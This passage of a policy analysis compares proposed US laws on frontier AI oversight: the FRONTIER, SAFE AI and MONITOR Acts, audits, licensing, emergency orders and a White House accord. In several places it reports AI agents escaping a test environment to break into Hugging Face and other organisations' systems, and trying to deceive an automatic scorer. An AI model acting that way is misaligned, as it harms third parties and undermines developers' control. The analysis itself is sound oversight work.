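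Schumer won the secret ballot for Democratic leader on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, Lee (2026) reported in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. The two men agree on most issues, and Van Hollen mainly argued that the party needed a new face after Schumer's decade as leader, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The result therefore does not show that Democratic senators oppose strict AI laws. While Van Hollen campaigned in public, Schumer gathered support in private conversations with senators, so any promises he made to them about AI may never become public. As majority leader, he will greatly influence which bills reach the floor.

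### Would a select committee help?

Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Several permanent committees have a claim to part of the subject, and Commerce oversees the department that contains NIST and CAISI. On 29 September Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan select committee, a special panel to coordinate AI policy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hickenlooper took up the idea in his letter. He wanted the panel to complement the existing committees and to have enough power and resources to keep pace with the technology.

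Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with House members, and wanted the existing committees to oversee AI companies more closely. A joint committee could help the two chambers agree on a bill early, but both would have to approve creating it, while a Senate select committee needs only the Senate's approval.

Either panel could build up expert staff and question companies in public, which would address some of Hickok and Rotenberg's complaints about closed-door proceedings. But joint and select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor. Unless the Senate gave a new panel that power, a bill to regulate frontier developers would probably still have to go through the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell has a plan and Cruz has an unfinished draft.

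The main risk of a select committee is delay, because senators might wait for its findings before voting on anything. Schumer's forums and roadmap took eleven months and ended with a request that the permanent committees write the laws. Senators could avoid a similar delay by asking the select committee to study the harder questions, such as a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the Commerce Committee worked on audits and incident reports.

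## Which federal bills rely on companies' own frameworks and outside audits?

The main federal proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June, and Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. Unlike the Senate proposals, the June and July versions have full legislative text. Both would require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and hire outsiders to check them. The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

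### The June draft

The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its section on frontier models closely follows California's SB 53. The draft text, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. These developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains their risk thresholds and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

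The biggest difference from California's law is the audit. A large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The verifier would check twice a year whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this a dramatic expansion of the audits in the Illinois law.

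Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, but more incidents would count. Loss of control over a model would qualify even if nobody was hurt, and so would a failure of its safeguards. Each violation could cost $1 million a day, and the US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general could do the same if they had signed up to receive the reports.

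The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, after which the framework and audit duties would lapse unless Congress renewed them. It also protected whistleblowers, including the contractors and former employees whom SB 53 leaves out. But it gave no official the power to stop a release. A verifier who found that a company's breach posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had up to seven days to tell the attorney general, who would then have had to go to court.

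DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected mainly to how much state law the draft would override.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft in response to such feedback. They removed the parts on jobs and research and narrowed the override of state law to the subjects the bill regulates. Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Two Republicans and two Democrats joined as cosponsors, and the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

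The table compares the two texts. Details of the July version come from the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in yearly revenue; most duties start above $500 million | All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for "large" and "very large" ones |
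| Framework duty | Large developers write, publish and comply with a framework | The same, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Audits | Twice a year, on compliance and adequacy | Yearly on compliance for large developers; at least every six months on adequacy for very large ones |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer hires a verifier licensed by CAISI | The developer hires both; only the adequacy verifier needs a federal licence |
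| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Enforcing office | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The July bill sorts companies mainly by how much they spend on AI. A large developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praised this approach for sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a dangerous model but had nothing to sell would not need a framework or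 an auditor. It would still have to report incidents and publish a report on each model it released.

The under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is a serious weakness, because better training methods may let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. If that model fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

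The shorter deadline for incident reports is a clear improvement. The bill also makes it a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, under the same narrow conditions as California's SB 53. But the sponsors dropped the June draft's category for failed safeguards. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because "loss of control" counts even without an injury. The bill does not define the phrase, so a company could dispute whether it applied. In a July release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin alluded to a model that had just escaped its developer's test environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

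The largest addition would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Companies could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Because these orders could cover development, they would come closer to the Seoul promise to halt than would the power to block releases that senators discussed in September.

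*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill's sponsors for doing little to set up the under secretary's office, which would have to enforce the bill. The June draft had at least given CAISI a list of duties and a budget. The sponsors also left out that draft's whistleblower protections. An office with few staff would depend heavily on employees and auditors to tell it what to look for.

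### Can an auditor be independent of the company that hires it?

Under the July bill, a developer chooses its compliance auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer could hire another auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR described a similar "soft pressure" to California senators.

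Licensed verifiers of very large developers would face stricter rules. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The July bill, unlike the June draft, exempts a verifier that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This change is sensible because it rewards verifiers for putting their doubts in writing.

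However, both versions would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

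Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to create a competitive market for verifiers. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also encourage verifiers to be lenient, because the developers are their customers. The licensing rules would have to prevent that leniency. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on the number of verifiers and any threats to their independence.

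There may also be too few verifiers at first. Very large developers would not need one until a year after the under secretary licensed the first verifier with room for a client, and would never need one if no verifier were licensed. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the duty might not take full effect until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### What Trahan added in November

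In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by calling for a committee vote in September and new language in the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan announced her revision on 19 November by releasing a section-by-section summary, with the full bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The announcement called it "her updated" act. It is unclear whether Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the July bill, supports the stricter version.

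The revision would guarantee access for independent evaluators. The July bill already gives auditors and verifiers a right to see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems, although developers may impose security rules such as a ban on taking notes. But that right covers only outsiders the developer has hired. METR had no such right when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The guarantee would add most if it also covered evaluators the developer had not chosen.

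Under the revision, the government would assign evaluators, so they would not have to please developers to be hired again. This would address the main weakness of the July bill. California's advisers made a similar suggestion the same month. However, some of the pressure on evaluators would then come from officials instead of companies. An administration friendly to the industry could choose lenient evaluators, and one hostile to a particular company could choose harsh ones. Publishing the criteria for assignments would help limit both risks.

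Corrective orders would fill a gap between advice and emergency powers. Under the July bill, a verifier recommends improvements, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether this is enough. A developer that missed the deadline could be fined, but the bill does not plainly require developers to follow the recommendations. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so a company could argue that it does not apply to developers. An emergency order would be available only if catastrophe was imminent. A corrective order would let the government require a specific repair earlier, enforceable through civil penalties and court orders.

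The revision would also require reports of near misses and of models deceiving their developers. Near misses are the more important addition. If an agent tries to break out of a test environment and a safeguard stops it, nobody has lost control of the model, but officials could learn which safeguards are under strain. The July bill already requires reports of deception, but only when there is a materially greater catastrophic risk and the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The revision would change little unless it relaxed those conditions. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer during a test of their hacking skills, and a company could dispute whether such a case meets either condition.

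### Would companies still be judged by their own rules?

The main criticism of this approach is that, without federal safety standards, a company is still judged largely by its own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the July bill leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. The group credits the sponsors with letting the government halt a release, but thinks Congress should debate whether the company should make the initial decision.

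Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill has "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards." The sponsors can cite two provisions as support: the under secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, and licensed verifiers must judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate.

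Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends the bill's lack of detailed technical standards by arguing that licensed verifiers can adapt as models and safety methods change. This is a good reason to keep test procedures out of the statute, but a weaker one for leaving out risk thresholds, because an agency could update those by regulation, as Senator Cantwell proposes. Two rival bills, the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, would give the government a larger role.

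The criticism is mostly right about developers that are large but not very large. Their yearly auditor checks only whether they have complied with their own framework. The federal minimum requirements could improve a poor framework, but the bill mainly requires the company to explain how it sets thresholds and makes decisions. It does not require officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. Trahan's summary treats the minimum requirements as binding on every framework, but the clause that creates the framework duty does not mention them. Since the $1 million penalty is for violations of that part of the bill, a developer might argue that it could not be fined for failing to meet the minimum requirements.

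The criticism is about half right for very large developers. The verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both, and it does not have to accept the company's thresholds. This federal standard is vague because the bill gives verifiers no common scale for comparing benefits and risks. Two competent verifiers could disagree, for example, about whether a model's potential to speed up the search for new medicines outweighs a slightly higher chance of a biological attack. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the developer could choose between verifiers. If the government assigned them instead, developers would lose that choice, but the standard would be no clearer.

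### The moved threshold under the revised bill

Suppose the invented developer is a very large developer and already has a licensed verifier. Its model crossed its threshold on 20 February. The company raised the threshold on 1 March and released the model on 8 March.

Under the July bill, the company could face a penalty of up to $9 million for the nine days before the change, because each day counts as a separate violation. That is a large penalty, at least by California's standards. The bill would allow the change itself, and the company would have until 31 March to publish a justification.

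The new threshold would not bind the verifier. If the verifier learned of the test result on 20 February and decided that day that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have to report to the developer and the under secretary by 27 February. The developer would then have until 6 March to respond, and the verifier until 13 March to give its opinion on the response. The release would fall during this exchange, and the procedure would not require the developer to delay it.

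Only an emergency order could stop the release. If the verifier concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by 23 February. The secretary would then have almost two weeks to suspend the release, but could decline to act if they doubted that catastrophe was imminent or did not want to confront the company.

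Trahan's revision would also let officials order the developer to restore its old threshold or hold the model back until its safeguards improved, and ask a court to enforce the order if the developer refused. Whether they could do so before 8 March would depend on how quickly they learned of the test. A crossed threshold might not count as a near miss, since no safeguard had yet failed and no model had misbehaved. If it did count, and the revision kept the 72-hour deadline, the report would be due by 23 February. Otherwise the government would depend on its assigned evaluator, who would need continuous access to test results. Someone who visited every six months could easily miss a release that took 16 days.

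## Which federal bills would have the government set standards or approve models?

Four proposals in Congress would give the government a larger role than the FRONTIER Act would. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without federal approval. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would have the government write safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make federal testing compulsory, and one by Senator Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. None has become law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless Congress acts in the last weeks of 2026, the sponsors will have to start again in January.

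### Licensing proposals before 2026

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first proposed licensing in 2023. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, companies would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body would have had the power to audit any company that applied for a licence.

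The idea had industry support at the time. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A 2024 bill in Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its drafters wanted the government to address extreme risks without making American companies lose their lead over foreign adversaries or keeping new companies out of the market. Opponents of the 2026 bills raise both concerns.

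The federal government then turned against licensing. According to CSIS, it was so concerned about overregulation that it opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Congress did not consider licensing again until after the incidents of 2026.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: compulsory tests without a pass mark

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a more cautious bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It is meant to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for federal oversight. Licensing might come later, after officials have tested some models.

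The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over material such as training data and model weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the department would attack each model with techniques at least as strong as those it expects outsiders to use. It would also arrange independent assessments where feasible. Each developer would then receive a formal report on its model's risks.

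A developer that refused to take part, or that deployed a system in breach of the bill, would be fined at least $1 million a day. That comes to $365 million a year, less than 4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, so Biometric Update's view that the fine would hurt even the largest companies is debatable. But the figure is a minimum, and a company could stop the fines by letting the government run its tests.

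Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as keeping a system off the market until it meets safety criteria, which probably makes it sound stricter than it is. The bill bans deployment by developers that haven't taken part in the programme, but it doesn't specify a result that a model must achieve. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department might have known that the imaginary developer's model had crossed its biological-weapons threshold on 20 February, but the developer could still have released it on 8 March if it had cooperated fully.

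Stricter rules would require a second law. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The bill requires this plan to draw on the test results, including any evidence that models can copy themselves, scheme against their operators or automate AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, supports this approach. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI expects the plan to give Congress a reason to act on up-to-date evidence.

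The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025. A year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the bill's sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Warner's AI Safety Board

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two levels of government access. His Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency could examine the model, but the bill would not make release depend on the government's approval or compel the developer to fix anything, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

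His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would go further by having an AI Safety Board oversee enforceable standards and giving the government access to models 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases. The 30-day limit is twice as long as California's, so federal officials might learn of some incidents from the state first.

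If the imaginary developer had given the government its model on 20 February, the day of the worrying test, the longer access period would have prevented release until 6 April, compared with 13 March under the Secure AI Act. The extra three and a half weeks would help officials only if they had a standard to apply and could enforce it, so the board matters more than the waiting period. The developer's change of threshold on 1 March would not have affected the board's standards.

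On 29 September Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the Senate floor by objecting to a request to pass it by unanimous consent. One senator's objection is enough to defeat such a request. Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled by that day.

The objection shows that a bill of this kind needs either a committee chair willing to take it up or a majority leader willing to give it floor time. We can't infer from the objection how many senators would have voted for Warner's bill.

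### How licensing would work under the MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer that compares the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, says the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime for advanced models. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

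Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, which the FRONTIER Act also uses, would evaluate the model, and the government would decide whether to approve it.

The imaginary developer would therefore have had a strong reason to disclose the 20 February test and fix the problem, because it could lose weeks of sales if its application were incomplete.

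The system would rely heavily on the evaluators, because an official who has never tested the model can hardly reject a detailed favourable report. Schiff (2026) praised placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wanted the law to require them everywhere. Their independence will depend on who selects and pays them, as with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Licensing could make the conflict of interest worse, because a developer waiting to launch a product has even more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. But a government that makes the final decision can reject an evaluator's conclusions.

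Deadlines are another difficult part of any licensing law. If a model is approved automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, an understaffed agency will approve models it has not examined, but without a deadline it could delay safe models for months. The law would also have to deal with updates, which can come soon after a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Requiring a full application for every new version would quickly use up evaluators' time, but exempting updates would let a company make large changes to a licensed model without a new review.

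Because this licence would cover only release, the Seoul commitment on development would remain voluntary. A company could still train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without applying for a licence.

### Government evaluators and federal standards in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) deals with that internal work more directly. Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Like several other bills, the draft would require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but it would also require them to meet safety standards set by the government.

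According to Hashim and colleagues, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or deployed them internally. The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September had called for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

Working inside the company should help evaluators learn about problems early. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, on terms that OpenAI set. A resident federal evaluator could have seen the hypothetical developer's test result within hours. But evaluators who spend months at a company may become too sympathetic to it, so the government might need to rotate them. It would also have to recruit people the companies would like to hire.

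Testing before internal deployment might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, when evaluators would still have been deciding whether the model was ready for use. The standards would therefore have to cover the test environment as well as the model.

### Power to block a release and issue emergency orders

The bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would let the commerce secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would let the secretary order a halt when a model posed a serious and immediate danger. In the same document, Jacobs called this authority "targeted" and said the bill would also impose civil penalties for violations.

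Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare. The MONITOR Act may be stricter on releases alone, since a developer would need permission for each one, while the SAFE AI Act relies on the secretary to intervene. The SAFE AI Act is stronger before release because its standards and evaluators would apply to models the company uses only internally.

### Liability for what a model does by itself

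The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious example, because OpenAI had not told its agents to break into another company and Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's terms as a customer.

Victims can already sue for negligence, but few could prove a lack of reasonable care without access to the developer's records. If the final text makes developers liable regardless of fault, victims would only need to show what the model did and how much damage it caused. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent harm even where no government standard exists.

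Liability is more useful for incidents like the one in July, where the victim survives and can sue, than for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

### Limits on the pace of progress

The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and that the bill is the first to address the issue directly.

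The Seoul commitments let a company improve its models as fast as it likes, as long as each model stays within the company's risk thresholds. The argument for a separate limit on pace is that people need time to test one generation of models before those models help build the next. If development becomes fast enough, a company could cross several thresholds before its evaluators finish testing for the first.

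Measuring the pace would be difficult, as Anthropic and METR found when they tried to judge whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a limit on them would miss improvements in training methods. The requirement for human oversight may be the easiest to enforce, since an evaluator can check whether a person approved an experiment. However, a tired employee who approves hundreds a day would still technically comply.

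Much also depends on who sets the bounds. If companies specify their own and CAISI must accept them, this part of the draft will work like another safety framework. If CAISI can reject a bound as too loose, the bounds become federal limits.

Even then, the draft would be milder than the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

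### The 18-month wait

Under the draft, the secretary would receive the emergency power almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

The government needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, and a rushed standard could be easy to meet without making a model safer. But large developers already publish frameworks and report incidents under California law, and these duties do not depend on new standards. Congress could therefore apply them within weeks and keep the longer delay for federal testing. Without such a change, the government would have to rely mostly on the emergency power for a year and a half, and the secretary would have no resident evaluators to warn of an emergency.

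Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still consulting experts and working with the relevant committees, so the timetable may change. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest bills with a formal Republican sponsor.

### Would approval take too long and cost too much?

A 45-day waiting period would take up much of the time between two OpenAI releases in the autumn of 2026. It would delay both useful products and fixes for security flaws. Supporters of review can reply that evaluators working inside the company could begin testing during training, so only the last tests would delay the release. OpenAI also survived a two-week pause in August and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Their reply is convincing only if Congress gives the regulator enough staff.

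A more serious version of the objection is that the government would delay products to run tests that cannot show whether they are safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that experts still can't say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It therefore favors licensed private verifiers, who could develop better tests, over having CAISI run the tests itself.

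But private verifiers would face the same gap in the science. An authority can also do some good with imperfect tests. It can refuse a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon without certifying that every other model is safe. The lack of reliable tests is a good reason not to treat a licence as a guarantee, and a reason to review models again after release.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. According to Solender, President Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump's claim is hard to believe of rules that apply only to the richest developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the FRONTIER Act's highest tier would include roughly five companies.

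The burden on newer companies is a better objection. OpenAI or Google can employ a department to prepare licence applications, while a start-up with one promising model may not be able to withstand the delay. Congress could reduce this burden by setting high thresholds, paying for the evaluations, or offering small developers a simpler review. It should be careful with exemptions, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how much its developer earns.

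### Who should have the power to stop a model?

An official who can block a product worth billions of dollars could abuse that power. A commerce secretary might delay a model whose developer had criticised the president, or approve one in exchange for a political favour. Licensing gives officials more opportunities to do this than an emergency power does, because every release needs their approval.

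Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that proposes a narrower power. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

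A narrow power is harder to abuse, but officials may be unable to use it in time. They would have to show that the danger was imminent, and a model that gradually makes weapons research easier may not meet that test until someone attempts an attack. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, so it has an interest in keeping the power narrow. Its spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies".

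Supporters of government standards reply that, for now, the companies selling these models decide whether they are safe enough. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when she released the SAFE AI outline. The coalition letter of 16 September argued that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

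This reply supports taking the decision away from companies, but it doesn't justify giving one official unlimited discretion. Published standards would help, because a developer could show a court that its model met them. Written reasons for each refusal, a fast appeal and orders that expire would also help. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, and the quality of those safeguards will matter as much as the strength of the official's power.

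### Would China benefit?

Trump also argued that President Xi had just announced China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. On this view, every week an American model spends under review gives Chinese developers more time to catch up.

The loss from a review with a firm deadline is fairly small. A 45-day review delays a model's sale by at most 45 days, and the developer can keep training its successor in the meantime. The rules could also apply to foreign companies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment covers interstate and foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that sold a covered model to American customers should face the same duty, though enforcing it would be harder if the company had no American offices.

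The objection is stronger against limits on the pace of development, which are meant to slow progress. American companies could lose their lead if they kept to such limits for years while Chinese companies did not. Even MIRI, which supports strict rules, argues that restraining only American developers would not be enough, because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. It wants the United States to coordinate with other countries, but none of these bills could compel China to cooperate.

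Speed alone does not make a country safer, though, because a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a weapon could harm Americans first. Limits on the pace of development are therefore easiest to justify as a power that CAISI could use when the danger was clear, preferably alongside an agreement with other countries.

### The five questions applied to each bill

The three newest bills would all leave stronger state laws in place. They differ most in who sets the standard and whether developers need permission to release a model.

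| Bill | Which companies does it cover? | What must they do? | How would an authority learn of a breach? | What would a breach cost? | Can the company rewrite the standard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal testing and hand over material on request | Energy Department tests | At least $1 million a day | No, but models need not achieve any particular result |
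| Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Frontier developers | Meet enforceable standards and give access 45 days before release | Access before release, and incident reports within 30 days or 72 hours | Enforcement action under the standards | No, the standards are federal |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | The government can keep the model off the market | No, the government decides whether to approve |
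| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Meet federal standards, publish a framework and accept testing before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company, and incident reports | Civil penalties, a blocked release, an emergency halt or liability to third parties | No for the safety standards; for limits on pace, it depends on CAISI's power to reject a company's figures |
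| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Frontier developers, with the most duties for the largest | Follow their own frameworks and give independent evaluators access | Government-assigned evaluators, and reports of incidents and near misses | Civil penalties, corrective orders or an emergency halt | Partly, because it has no binding federal safety standards |

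## What can the executive branch require without a new law?

The executive branch can punish some misleading promises and restrict exports of AI models without a new law, but it has no general power to make frontier developers keep the Seoul commitments. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 and the deadlines its signatories accepted on 3 December are voluntary. President Trump said in September that the government's existing powers were adequate. The strongest of these powers is probably export control, which the Commerce Department used in June to force two Anthropic models off the market for up to 18 days. It did so without a published standard, and lawyers doubt that the law allowed it.

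### Four promises on a single page

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

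1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
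4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The wording about hacking was a response to recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

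### What the accord adds to Seoul, and what it leaves out

The accord's main addition to the Seoul commitments is its signatories' promise to use an outside auditor. A Seoul signatory can comply by disclosing that no outsiders assess its models. The accord's provisions for an internal team and a board committee are also more specific than Seoul's promise to assign staff and resources. They address a weakness in many safety frameworks, which lacked any internal audit.

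The accord's omissions are more serious. It has no risk thresholds, and the companies do not promise to halt if a model is too dangerous, to publish a framework or the auditor's findings, or to share anything with the government.

Without thresholds, the audit is also less useful. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" is checking that they do what the company wants. The imaginary developer that raised its biological-weapons threshold on 1 March could pass such an audit on 2 March. Tom Wheeler similarly objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

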